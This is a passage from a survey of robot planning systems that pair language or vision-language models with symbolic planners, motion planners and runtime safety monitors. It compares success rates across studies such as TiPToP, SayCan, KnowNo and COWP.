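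The wording of a task can also change the result. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 34% of blocks-world tasks in English but only 12.5% of the same tasks in PDDL. DeepSeek V3's average on ACPBench Hard rose from 39% to 47% when Kokel and colleagues added the PDDL files to the English description. These are older models, and the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest the effect is getting smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 14 fewer tasks when the names in the files were changed, while the planners' scores stayed the same.

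## Turning a symbolic plan into robot movement

A plan can pass every check by the validator VAL and still be impossible for a robot to carry out. A domain file typically describes an object with a few facts, such as whether anything is on top of it, and leaves out the shape of the gripper, the reach of the arm and the exact positions of nearby objects. Task and motion planning (TAMP) deals with this by choosing the robot's actions and movements together. Paulius, Agostini and colleagues argue in *Bootstrapping Object-Level Planning with Large Language Models* that a robot needs both kinds of planning. Motion planning finds paths for the arm that avoid collisions, but most tasks are too complex for it alone, so a symbolic planner has to choose the actions.

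### From a camera image to a moving arm

Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, describe an open-source system that covers every layer between a request and a movement. In one example, a user asks a robot arm to serve peanut butter crackers on each of two trays. The table also holds other snacks and a soda can. The system works as follows:

1. A camera on the arm's wrist takes two images from slightly different positions. Neural networks use them to estimate how far away each point is and to propose ways of grasping the objects.
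2. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), labels the objects and translates the request into a symbolic goal. To do this, it has to distinguish the two packets of peanut butter crackers from similar snacks.
3. A symbolic planner lists sequences of actions that would reach the goal, without choosing any grasps or positions. These sequences are called plan skeletons.
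4. An optimizer looks for grasps, placements and arm positions that make a skeleton physically possible, and a motion planner computes the paths between them.
5. A controller moves the arm to within 5 millimetres of the planned path. The system takes no more images, so it can't detect a slipped grasp.

The camera replaces the written description of the home that LLM+P's tidying robot needed.

### A packet blocked by a can

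In this example, the soda can blocks every possible grasp of the left packet. A simplified problem file could still list the packet as reachable:

```
(:init (handempty) (clear can) (reachable can)
       (clear left-packet) (reachable left-packet)
       (clear right-packet) (reachable right-packet))
(:goal (and (on left-packet left-tray)
            (on right-packet right-tray)))
```

Each fact is true in a narrow sense, since nothing is on top of the packet and the arm can reach it. The shortest plan has four actions, which pick up and place each packet in turn, and a validator would accept it. But every grasp the optimizer tries on the left packet makes the gripper collide with the can.

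TiPToP's planner also lists longer skeletons, including one that first moves the can elsewhere on the table. When the shorter skeletons fail, the optimizer tries this one and finds a solution. In the simplified version, this plan has six actions.

A program can also turn the failed movement into a new fact and run the symbolic search again:

```
while True:
    plan = find_plan(facts, goal)
    if plan is None:
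        return None
    movements, failure = find_movements(plan)
    if failure is None:
        return movements
    facts.add(("blocks", failure.obstacle, failure.target))
```

Here the program would add `(blocks can left-packet)`. The domain file must then include a further precondition for picking up an object:

```
(forall (?y) (not (blocks ?y ?target)))
```

This condition rules out the four-action plan, so a valid plan has to move the can before picking up the left packet. The action that moves an object must also delete the facts about what that object blocks, or the packet would stay blocked.

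These constraints can be wrong. Many motion planners work by trying sample positions, so failing to find a path within a time limit doesn't prove that none exists. If the program treats the failure as final, it may rule out the only plan that works.

Information about a failed movement can also go back to a language model. In *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model proposes subgoals, and the TAMP program PDDLStream looks for actions and movements to achieve each one. PDDLStream extends PDDL with calls to outside procedures that suggest grasps, check for collisions and plan paths. If it finds no solution, the model's next prompt includes the failed subgoal and any available details, such as which collisions occurred and what the robot is holding.

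### Which layer fails most often

Because TiPToP has separate layers, its developers could trace each failure to one of them. In 173 trials of rearranging objects on a table with a real robot, 55 failed:

| Layer | Failures | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 31 | The gripper missed the object or lost its grip |
| Estimating shapes | 13 | The estimated shape was too large or too small |
| Vision-language model | 6 | The model missed an object or put it in the wrong place |
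| Task and motion planner | 5 | The planner found no solution in time |

A perfect planner would have prevented at most five of these failures. Most of the others were physical, and the robot might have recovered from many of them by looking again and retrying the grasp. These were tabletop tasks, so planning errors could cause a larger share of failures in tasks that need long plans.

### Reading the starting facts from images

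TiPToP measures object positions and uses its vision-language model mainly for labels and goals. In other systems, the model also supplies symbolic facts, such as whether a door is open. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with having the model plan directly from images.

When the model supplies the facts, a program turns each possible fact into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robot is holding a bowl. Fast Downward uses the answers as its initial state. The program asks the model more questions to check the preconditions before each action and the effects afterwards. If an answer doesn't match what the planner expected, the program checks all the facts again and makes a new plan.

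The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved by five open-weight models with 27 to 78 billion parameters. Each domain had 75 tasks.

| | Blocks world | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplies facts to a planner | 46 | 5 |
| Model plans directly | 9 | 34 |

In blocks world, the stronger models judged most kinds of fact almost perfectly. In the household tasks, even the strongest models were less than 90% accurate on whether an object was reachable, whether something was open, and whether two things were next to each other. A task could require up to 120 such judgements, and a single mistake could prevent the robot from completing it.

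If the model wrongly reports that a precondition is false, the planner may fail to find a plan. Wrongly reporting that one is true may cause the robot to keep attempting an impossible action.

Direct planning did better in the household tasks partly because the models had prior knowledge of how such tasks usually go. When Merler and colleagues gave one model blank images, its success rate stayed at 24% in the household tasks but fell from 16% to 4% in blocks world.

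All of these tests ran in simulation, where the simulator jumped straight to the result of each action instead of simulating the movement. The simulator also supplied facts about objects outside the camera's view. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern as the open models, but the strongest models of late 2026 may judge images more accurately.

A robot may also have to look for the facts it needs. Tanaka and colleagues simulated a kitchen in which closed doors hid the ingredients for chicken soup. Their system first has the robot open doors and inspect the contents. The vision-language model then decides whether to plan, keep looking or stop. When asked only to make chicken soup, GPT-5.5 completed the recipe in 95% of runs with this inspection stage and 15% without it. The stage raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's completion rate from 0% to 35%.

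The recipe included salt and pepper, which the request did not mention. Without the inspection stage, GPT-5.5 still heated the chicken and water in 85% of runs. Many of its failures were therefore unseasoned soups that a user might have accepted.

The benefit was clearest when the request included a carrot that wasn't in the kitchen. GPT-5.5 searched everywhere relevant and then stopped in 95% of runs, compared with 15% when its prompt only told it to explore and to stop if the task was impossible. Each condition had only 20 runs, and the tests assumed that the robot recognized every visible object correctly.

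### Choosing skills by usefulness and feasibility

In 2022 and 2023, researchers tried several other ways of connecting language models to robots. SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, has no symbolic planner. The robot has a library of trained skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". At each step, SayCan chooses the skill π with the highest value of

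p(ℓ_π | i) · p(c_π | s, ℓ_π).

Here i is the instruction, ℓ_π is the skill's description, s is the current situation and c_π means that the skill succeeds. The first factor measures usefulness as the probability that the language model assigns to the description as the next step. The second measures feasibility, which a separate neural network estimates from the camera image. After the robot carries out the skill, the program adds it to the prompt and repeats the process until the most probable next step is "done".

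Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. With made-up numbers, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.5 for usefulness and 0.1 for feasibility, which multiply to 0.05. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on a real mobile robot with 101 instructions, which needed anything from one skill to more than ten. Human raters judged the results:

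| | Correct plan | Successful execution |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the robot learned its skills | 84% | 74% |
| Real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |

Without the feasibility scores, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. Moving to the real kitchen hardly affected the plans but made the skills less reliable. In a further test with drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them.

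SayCan checks only whether the next skill will work, so an early choice can make a later step impossible. For example, a robot that has to slide a box under a low shelf might most easily grasp the box from above, but its hand would then hit the shelf. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia et al., 2023) addresses this by checking the feasibility of whole sequences. If a grasp from above succeeds with probability 0.95 but leaves only a 0.1 chance of placing the box, the whole sequence has a 0.095 chance of success. If a grasp from the side succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaves a 0.9 chance of placing the box, the sequence has a 0.72 chance, so the side grasp is better despite its riskier first step.

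*AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) also uses the language model as a translator, as in LLM+P, but the model translates into signal temporal logic. This language can express conditions on positions and times, such as reaching a door within ten seconds without touching a wall. A solver then finds the movements. The model also checks its translation for mistakes in syntax and meaning, but it can miss some, as the language-model critics of PDDL files can.

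TiPToP divides the work similarly, but its vision-language model interprets both the scene and the request, and its planner computes grasps and paths as well as the order of the actions.

### Robot programs written by a language model

In an LLM program, people write the code and the code calls the model. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, reversed this by having a model write the robot's program. The prompt lists functions for locating and moving objects and shows a few examples of instructions with their code. If someone asks the robot to push a cup to the right in 5-centimetre steps until it is past a plate, the model might write:

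```
while find("cup").x < find("plate").x:
    target = find("cup").shift(x=0.05)
    move_object("cup", target)
```

The loop locates the cup again after every step, so the robot can respond to the result without another model call. If the model uses a function that doesn't exist, the system calls the model again to write it.

In a simulated test with blocks and bowls, the programs completed 80% of multi-step tasks and 62% of tasks that required spatial reasoning, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, although the prompt had not shown instructions of these kinds. CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, completed almost none of these tasks. Liang and colleagues also demonstrated the method on real robots but did not measure its success rates on them. The method assumes that every instruction is feasible.

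ProgPrompt (Singh et al.), from the same period, adds checks to the program. Its prompt looks like the start of a Python file, with the available actions as imports and the objects in a list. The model completes the file with a plan that includes assertions about the robot's surroundings. Before opening a dishwasher, for instance, the program checks that the robot is close to it, and moves the robot closer if it isn't. An assertion works much like a PDDL precondition, but the program checks it only if the model includes it.

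### Coding agents that control robots

How well such programs work depends heavily on the functions people provide. In *Code as Policies*, one function could pick up an object and place it elsewhere. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks with functions at different levels of detail. Success rates fell as they replaced ready-made functions with basic ones, such as those for finding an object's outline or calculating the arm's joint angles. With basic functions and one attempt, no model matched the programs the researchers wrote themselves, which succeeded 88.5% of the time.

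Feedback narrowed the gap. Error messages and printed output helped most models, but adding camera images directly to the prompt gave worse results than text feedback alone. Having a separate vision-language model describe the changes in words worked better. CaP-Agent0, which combines such descriptions with a library of reusable functions and several candidate programs per turn, matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. But the agent could revise its code after seeing the results, while the human programs ran only once.

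Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, in simulation and tested its programs on a real arm. Training raised its success rate on the arm from 24% to 84% for lifting a cube and from 12% to 76% for stacking one cube on another, with 25 trials per task.

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two agents. One writes and tests tools for complete motions, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The other chooses a tool, looks at the result and chooses again. On five simulated tasks, including pouring, folding clothes and stacking blocks, four models succeeded in 53% of episodes with these tools and 18% when they chose each arm movement themselves. Two of the models succeeded in 56% of episodes when they looked at the result after each motion, but only 24% when they wrote the whole program in advance with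 the same tools.

Each model ran only five episodes per task, and one tool contained much of the solution to a block-swapping task. Without that task, overall performance improved from 22.5% to 42.5%. The system is also slow, averaging 9 to 20 minutes per episode.

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. It gave eight coding agents 456 difficult simulated tasks, such as assembling a fan or putting groceries away. The agents could control the robot directly, or write programs or train a neural network to control it. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% with only the robot's sensors, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25%. Each agent had one attempt per task, and the set excluded many tasks that current agents already solve.

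For 391 of the tasks, the researchers also gave agents full access to the simulator, including the exact state of every object and unlimited resets. GPT-6 Astra then solved 77%, compared with 30% from sensors alone. Further runs show how much each kind of access contributed:

| Access given to GPT-6 Astra | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sensors only, in a separate run | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
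| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
| Sensors, exact state and resets | 68% |

Perfect perception would therefore have closed less than half of the gap. Being able to retry helped more, especially in steps that require precision. When Claude Opus 5.5 tried to mount the front guard of a fan, it held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off the axis, but the limit was 5 degrees. A real robot can often retry a grasp, but it can't reset the world to restore a broken part.

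In most of these tests, the simulation paused while the agent was reasoning. The agents also attempted 54 of the tasks in real time. GPT-6 Astra solved 17 of these in real time, compared with 23 when the simulation paused.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no separate planner. According to *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026), it takes images and instructions as input and directly outputs robot actions. One reason to prefer a single network, according to *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), is that errors in a modular system can build up across perception, reasoning and control. The same paper notes that end-to-end methods need many demonstrations and often have trouble with unfamiliar objects and settings.

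Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP with π0.5-DROID, a VLA fine-tuned on 350 hours of robot demonstrations. TiPToP used no robot training data. The table shows successful trials in 28 scenes, five of them simulated:

| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pick-and-place | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| With distracting objects | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Requiring interpretation, such as "the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
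| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Total | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

The VLA did slightly better on simple tasks, partly because it keeps observing the scene as it moves and can retry a missed grasp. It also moved a banana into a bin in nine of ten simulated trials, while TiPToP failed every time because it models curved objects with their hollows filled in.

In the hardware trials alone, TiPToP succeeded 61% of the time and the VLA 31%. TiPToP's lead was smaller, 56% to 36%, in the 15 scenes that a team at another university tested. Members of that team are also co-authors of the paper.

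A VLA can outperform TiPToP when it is trained on data from the simulators used in the test. On MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, MolmoBot, a VLA trained this way, had an average success rate of 60.1%, compared with 46.1% for TiPToP and 13.6% for π0.5-DROID. VLAs can also learn movements that are hard to break into symbolic actions. *Look Before Acting* (2026) reports that its VLA had a 100% success rate in both stages of pouring cola into a bottle with a real robot arm, while π0.5 reached 70% in the second stage.

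Changes to a familiar task are a particular weakness. When Fu and colleagues changed which object the instruction referred to, π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of simulated trials on average, while CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 14–18%. When objects swapped places instead, π0.5 did better in two of three sets of tasks. Both systems failed most of the time.

Shen and colleagues suggest using VLAs as skills that a planner can call. The VLA could open a drawer, for example, and TiPToP could then work out how to pack it. SayCan already used a language model to choose among trained skills, but a symbolic planner also needs a description of when each skill will work and what it will change. The researchers added a whiteboard-wiping skill to TiPToP in less than a day, using two new predicates, one planning action and a controller. A VLA's preconditions are harder to write down because they depend on what the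 network learned from its demonstrations. Shen and colleagues leave this combination to future work, so their comparison shows that the two approaches have different weaknesses but not how well they would work together.

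## Reliability and flexibility when a robot's world changes

TiPToP takes no images once its arm starts moving, so it doesn't detect when a cup slips out of the gripper. A household robot also has to deal with missing objects and with people who leave out details.

Reliability is the share of runs in which a robot reaches its goal without breaking a rule. Flexibility is the range of instructions and surprises it can handle without anyone changing its code, rules or skills. Testers can measure flexibility by listing instructions and surprises beforehand and counting how many the robot handles.

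Measures of reliability and flexibility depend on the test conditions. *DiMuRe* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 fixed robot programs in simulation. The programs completed all 90 runs without a disturbance, but only 58.7% of 801 runs with a scheduled disturbance, such as an object moving. Whether such a program is reliable enough depends on how often disturbances occur where the robot works.

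### One request and three surprises

Suppose that someone asks a robot to bring a cup of water to the table. Three things could go wrong: the cup is missing from the cupboard, it slips out of the gripper on the way, or the home has two tables. Here is how four designs would typically respond:

| | Missing cup | Dropped cup | Two tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Stops, unless the programmer wrote an alternative | Tries again if the code checks the grasp | Uses the table named in the code |
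| LLM+P | Stops, because the plan needs that cup | Carries on with an empty gripper | Uses the table the model put in the goal |
| Language model with feedback | May fetch a glass, or something unsuitable | Tries again after a report of the failure | May ask or may guess |
| Hybrid of planner and model | Adds glasses to the planner's rules and plans again | Plans again from the new situation | Asks if both tables are plausible |

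The dropped cup is the easiest of these problems to fix in LLM+P. The software can run the planner again after every action:

```
while not holds(goal, state):
    plan = find_plan(domain, state, goal)
    if plan is None:
        return "no plan"
    carry_out(plan[0])
    state = observe()
```

This kind of replanning doesn't call the language model again. It works if the predicates can express that the cup is on the floor and the domain file has an action for picking it up from there. But the planner can't use a glass if the rules allow only cups, and if the language model put the wrong table in the goal, every new plan will lead to the wrong table.

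### Feedback in words

SayCan chose each skill assuming that the previous one had worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added reports in plain English to the model's prompt after each action. A success detector reports whether the skill worked, and an object recognizer lists what is in view. The model can also ask a person a question, and the answer goes into the prompt.

In one test, a real robot arm had to finish a tower of three blocks and sort objects on a table while the researchers added small random errors to its movements. When the model received a list of objects only at the start, the arm succeeded in 20% of runs. Updating the list after each action raised this to 45%, and instead reporting whether each action had succeeded raised it to 40%. With both, the arm succeeded in 90% of runs. The plans left out objects that had been hidden at the start if the list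 was not updated, and the arm did not retry failed grasps without success reports.

In a kitchen, people deliberately interfered with a mobile robot while it worked. The table shows the percentage of successful runs with this interference:

| | SayCan | With success reports | With success and object reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 12.5 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Handling objects and moving around | 0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
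| Using drawers | 0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

These percentages are rough, because the kitchen experiment had only 120 runs for 18 combinations of system, task type and condition.

Feedback could also lead the model to a different solution. When a person pointed out that a block was too heavy to lift, the model proposed finding a lighter one. At other times it ignored reports of which objects were present and chose actions for objects that weren't there. In the kitchen, people supplied these reports, so the results don't show how well the method works with a robot's own vision.

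More recent systems can replan from camera images. In *LERa* (2025), a vision-language model uses an image of the scene to explain what has to change and write a new plan. LERa replanned successfully in 15 of 18 trials, but it relies on the robot's existing software to detect that an action has failed.

### Adding common sense to the planner's rules

A language model can also supply knowledge that a domain file lacks. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling*, built a system called COWP that changes the rules during a task:

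1. A classical planner finds a plan with the existing rules.
2. Before each action, the program asks GPT-3 whether the action still makes sense, for example whether a robot should fill a cup with water if the cup is dirty.
3. If GPT-3 answers no, the program adds a precondition to the action, records the new fact and runs the planner again.
4. If the planner finds no plan, the program asks GPT-3 whether other available objects could replace the cup. If GPT-3 accepts a bowl, the program extends the action to bowls.
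5. If several objects would work, GPT-3 picks the most suitable.

The original rule lets the robot fill a cup if it is holding the cup, the cup is empty and the tap beside it is running. After the dirty cup, the program adds one more condition:

```
(not (is_dirty ?c))
```

To collect realistic surprises, the researchers asked 112 people what might go wrong in 12 household tasks and got 1,085 usable answers. They then simulated 150 runs of each task, with a 10% chance of a surprise at every action. Six volunteers judged the plans.

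| | Tasks completed (%) | Surprises handled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COWP | 67.8 | 36.9 |
| ProgPrompt | 61.8 | 30.1 |
| Planner with an external knowledge base | 55.1 | 17.3 |
| Inner Monologue, without human answers | 54.0 | 22.1 |
| Planner with replanning only | 44.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3 plans without feedback | 10.2 | 0.0 |

A plan of eight actions has a 0.9^8 = 43% chance of meeting no surprise. The planner that could only replan therefore scored about as well as if it had completed only the runs without surprises. COWP did better than either the planner or GPT-3 alone, but still failed to handle nearly two-thirds of the surprises. The robot could not have fixed some of them, such as a power cut.

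This comparison used GPT-3, and newer models would probably produce better advice. The simulator also supplied each surprise as a stated fact, whereas a real robot would first have to notice that the cup was dirty.

Ding and colleagues argue that the planner keeps COWP's plans sound, but they are sound only relative to rules that now include GPT-3's answers. They mention that GPT-3 might suggest drinking water from a pan, which is merely odd. If it also accepted a container that had held bleach, the planner would produce a plan that was equally valid under those rules but unsafe.

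### Asking a person

When an instruction is ambiguous, a robot can ask for help, but it needs a way to decide when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called KnowNo. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model assigns a probability to each option, and the program keeps those above a threshold. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

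The threshold comes from N example situations in which people have marked the right option. If f(x)_y is the probability that the model gives option y in situation x, each example gets the score

κ_i = 1 − f(x_i)_{y_i},

which is high when the model gave the right option a low probability. Let ε be the failure rate that the user accepts. The program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, called q̂. In a new situation, it keeps every option with

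f(x)_y ≥ 1 − q̂.

With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, q̂ is the 341st score. Suppose this score is 0.8, which makes the threshold 0.2. If the model gives the dining table a probability of 0.6 and the coffee table 0.3, the robot asks which one the person means. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, it goes to the dining table.

This procedure, known as conformal prediction, keeps the right option with probability at least 1 − ε, because the score of a new situation drawn in the same way as the examples is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of scores. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples, so KnowNo adjusts the threshold to make it also hold, with 99% confidence, for the particular set it uses.

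The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because the robot then asks for help more often. On a set of kitchen tasks, KnowNo planned correctly 87% of the time with both PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, but the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

Errors build up in tasks with several steps, so KnowNo scores each example task as a whole, using the lowest probability the model assigned to the right action at any step. In a test with a real robot arm that sorted food according to a person's preferences, the target success rate was 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of tasks.

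The guarantee holds only if the text given to the model includes every relevant object, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen action. The last condition did not always hold in the kitchen tests on a real robot. The robot chose the right action 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks.

New situations must also come from the same distribution as the examples. A calibration done in one kitchen may not hold in another, and the examples are least likely to cover unusual situations. A robot also can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) points out that robots can't detect some failures on their own, including misunderstood instructions and wrongly recognized objects.

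### Plans that suit the person sharing the task

Sometimes a robot has to account for a person's condition. In *PlanCollabNL*, Izquierdo-Badiola, Canal and colleagues consider a user who wants to tidy the kitchen with a robot and mentions having back pain. Writing rules for every such condition in advance would be impractical.

In their system, GPT-3 turns the request into subgoals, such as storing a spoon in a drawer, and a program discards any that the domain file can't express. GPT-3 then checks which of the others make sense and advises which ones each partner should preferably do or avoid. The program translates this advice into costs:

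```
(= (used_to_clean_cost human mop floor) 100)
```

Because the planner minimizes total cost, it normally assigns the mopping to the robot. The system took 4.7 seconds on average, and GPT-3 accounted for 4.2 of those.

The researchers tested 28 conditions in four scenarios each. When a condition should have affected some of the subgoals, GPT-3 identified the right ones 71–77% of the time. When a condition should have affected none, GPT-3 left the subgoals unchanged at least 96% of the time. The system can't handle subgoals that must happen in a certain order, and the researchers had not yet tried it on a real robot.

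A cost expresses a preference, so the planner can still assign a high-cost action if the alternatives cost even more. That may be acceptable for someone who dislikes mopping, but it isn't a safe way to encode another of the researchers' examples, a robot that can't get wet.

### Enforcing rules during execution

Rules that must never be broken need a separate check. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, put a monitor between a language model and the robot. GPT-4 translates rules from English into linear temporal logic, and an expert checks the resulting formulas. For the robot fetching water, one rule might be that it can't leave the kitchen while the tap is running:

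G ¬(tap_on ∧ ¬in_kitchen),

where G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

Software turns the formulas into an automaton, which tracks which parts of the rules past actions have satisfied or triggered. Before each action, the monitor works out what the action would change. If the result would break a rule, the monitor blocks the action, and a model call explains the problem in English. The planning model then receives the explanation and chooses again.

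The following results come from simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. The last column gives the reliability calculated from the other two columns, as a range where they don't determine it exactly.

| | Reached the goal (%) | Broke no rule (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 94 | 30 | 24–30 |
| GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt | 100 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-4 with a monitor, formulas unchecked | 88 | 94 | 82–88 |
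| GPT-4 with a monitor, formulas checked by experts | 98 | 100 | 98 |

GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt had the highest success rate, but it broke a rule in almost half of its runs. On a real robot with up to ten rules, it reached the goal in 98% of runs but followed all the rules in only 34%, and in none of the runs with more than five rules. With the monitor and checked formulas, the robot also reached the goal in 98% of runs and never broke a rule. The monitor stopped any task that contradicted the rules.

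Newer models probably follow written rules better than GPT-4 did in 2023. But a monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so a developer can replace the model without checking the rules again.

### What a monitor cannot catch

The perfect safety score depends on the monitor having accurate information about the state of the world. In the household tests, it read the state directly from the simulator. If a real robot's camera fails to show that the tap is running, the monitor will let the robot leave the kitchen, and the log will contain no violation.

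A monitor also can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote, so a robot may carry water over a laptop if no rule forbids it. *HomeGuard* (2026) argues that rule-based guards struggle in cluttered homes because objects can interact in too many ways for people to write all the necessary predicates by hand. Time limits are a particular problem. According to *SafeMind* (2025), manuals rarely state them, and a safe cooking time for rice can depend on the type of rice and the heat.

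Mistranslated rules can also cause failures. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn written laboratory rules into monitors. One rule blocks a robot from pouring hydrochloric acid into a container that holds sodium hypochlorite. On rules from sources that were not in the training data, the best version reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time. Unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of simulated runs with the trained model, compared with 39.5% with an untrained version. Both versions used monitors, so the improvement came from better translation, but experts should still check the formulas because many runs remained unsafe.

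*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes RoboGuard, which reduced the share of unsafe plans that a robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. But RoboGuard checks a plan before execution starts, so it can't respond if a child walks into the room halfway through.

Language models can fill some of these gaps by inferring rules while the robot works. *RoboSafe* (2025) has a vision-language model review the robot's recent actions, write safety conditions as code and trigger replanning when the robot violates one. It reduced risky events by 36.8% compared with earlier safeguards. Such rules can cover unanticipated hazards, but no expert has checked them.

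### Recent tests with disturbances

Yi and colleagues measured how much different kinds of recovery add to a fixed program. The simplest reuses a recorded movement. If an object has moved by a distance δ, the system shifts each point q of the recorded grasp to

q′ = q + δ.

If that fails, the system tries ready-made skills, such as a new grasp based on the object's measured shape. In the full version, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can also write new code, usually after the original program has ended.

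| | Undisturbed runs completed (%) | Disturbed runs completed (%) | Average time per disturbed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 100 | 58.7 | 4.7 s |
| With reused movements and recovery skills | 100 | 77.7 | 5.5 s |
| With replanning by the language model as well | 100 | 81.9 | 19.6 s |

Reusing movements alone raised the score to 73.7%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary code that shifts a known movement. When an object slipped in the gripper, the original program completed 38 of 90 runs. Local recovery raised this to 70, and replanning by the language model raised it to 76.

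The language model took a lot of time and computation. It was used in 180 of the 801 runs, averaging 63 seconds and about 910,000 input tokens in each. The full system completed 34 more tasks than the version without the model, at about 4.8 million input tokens per extra task. The full system was also allowed more movement steps, so the model may not account for the whole gain.

Recovery could also make things worse. When the place where an object belonged moved by 6 centimetres, recovery without the language model lowered the number of completed runs from 79 to 67, although it raised the number from 49 to 77 out of 90 when the place moved by 12 centimetres. The main results leave out the 6-centimetre runs. Including them gives 61.6% for the original program, 77.3% with local recovery and 81.4% for the full system, so the overall result still holds.

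The system had more trouble identifying faults than fixing them. Of 161 faults that the researchers could label independently, it identified 57 correctly, and the robot then completed the task in 54 of those cases. The system can sometimes recover without a correct diagnosis, but better detection could help. All these tests ran in simulation.

None of these versions used a classical planner. Ding and colleagues tested a planner and language models on the same surprises, but only with GPT-3. Paulius and colleagues compared direct planning with LLM+P on three simulated block tasks, using a version of GPT-4o and no disturbances. Direct planning succeeded in 16–34% of runs and took 8 to 24 seconds to produce a plan. LLM+P succeeded in 34–46% of runs and used about twice as many tokens. Its planning time was at most 0.05 seconds, but this seems to exclude the model call that writes the problem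 file. The success rates should also be treated with caution, because on two of the tasks LLM+P is reported to have succeeded more often than it finished its plans. Neither system could recover if the robot knocked a block over.

Evidence from web agents suggests that a plan's format affects how it changes during replanning. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared model-written plans with human ones before and after agents had explored a website. After replanning, 35% of the steps in English plans matched no human step, compared with 15.4% in PDDL plans. But the share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Agents still completed more subgoals after replanning with either kind of plan.

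### Whether reliability and flexibility must conflict

The best argument that reliability and flexibility must conflict is that every guarantee covers only what someone has described. A planner's guarantee covers the states that its predicates can express, KnowNo's covers situations like its examples, and a monitor's covers its written rules. An event that nobody anticipated may fall outside all three. To replace a missing cup with a glass, for example, the robot has to rely on a judgement that nobody has verified. Better models will make such judgements more accurate, but they won't guarantee that the judgements are correct.

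The best argument for flexibility is that flexible systems have been more reliable when things went wrong. A robot that fails whenever a cup is missing isn't reliable in a home where cups often go missing. In Yi and colleagues' programs, recovery raised the completion rate for disturbed runs from 58.7% to 77.7%, and no undisturbed runs failed. COWP completed more tasks than a planner that could only replan. With checked formulas, GPT-4 never broke a rule, even though it was free to choose its own actions.

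The evidence supports the second view for success rates and the first for guarantees. A designer can therefore reserve guarantees for a short list of events that must never happen, and let a language model handle the rest. For the running tap, the monitor would get more reliable information from a flow sensor than from a camera image. The decision to use a glass instead of a cup needs no guarantee, as long as a rule excludes containers that have held chemicals.

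This arrangement still has drawbacks. Replanning with a language model took about a minute in the runs that used it, and KnowNo's robot needed a person's help in most of its tasks. Completed runs also fell from 79 to 67 after a 6-centimetre shift, which shows that a flexible system has to recognize when to keep a working plan.
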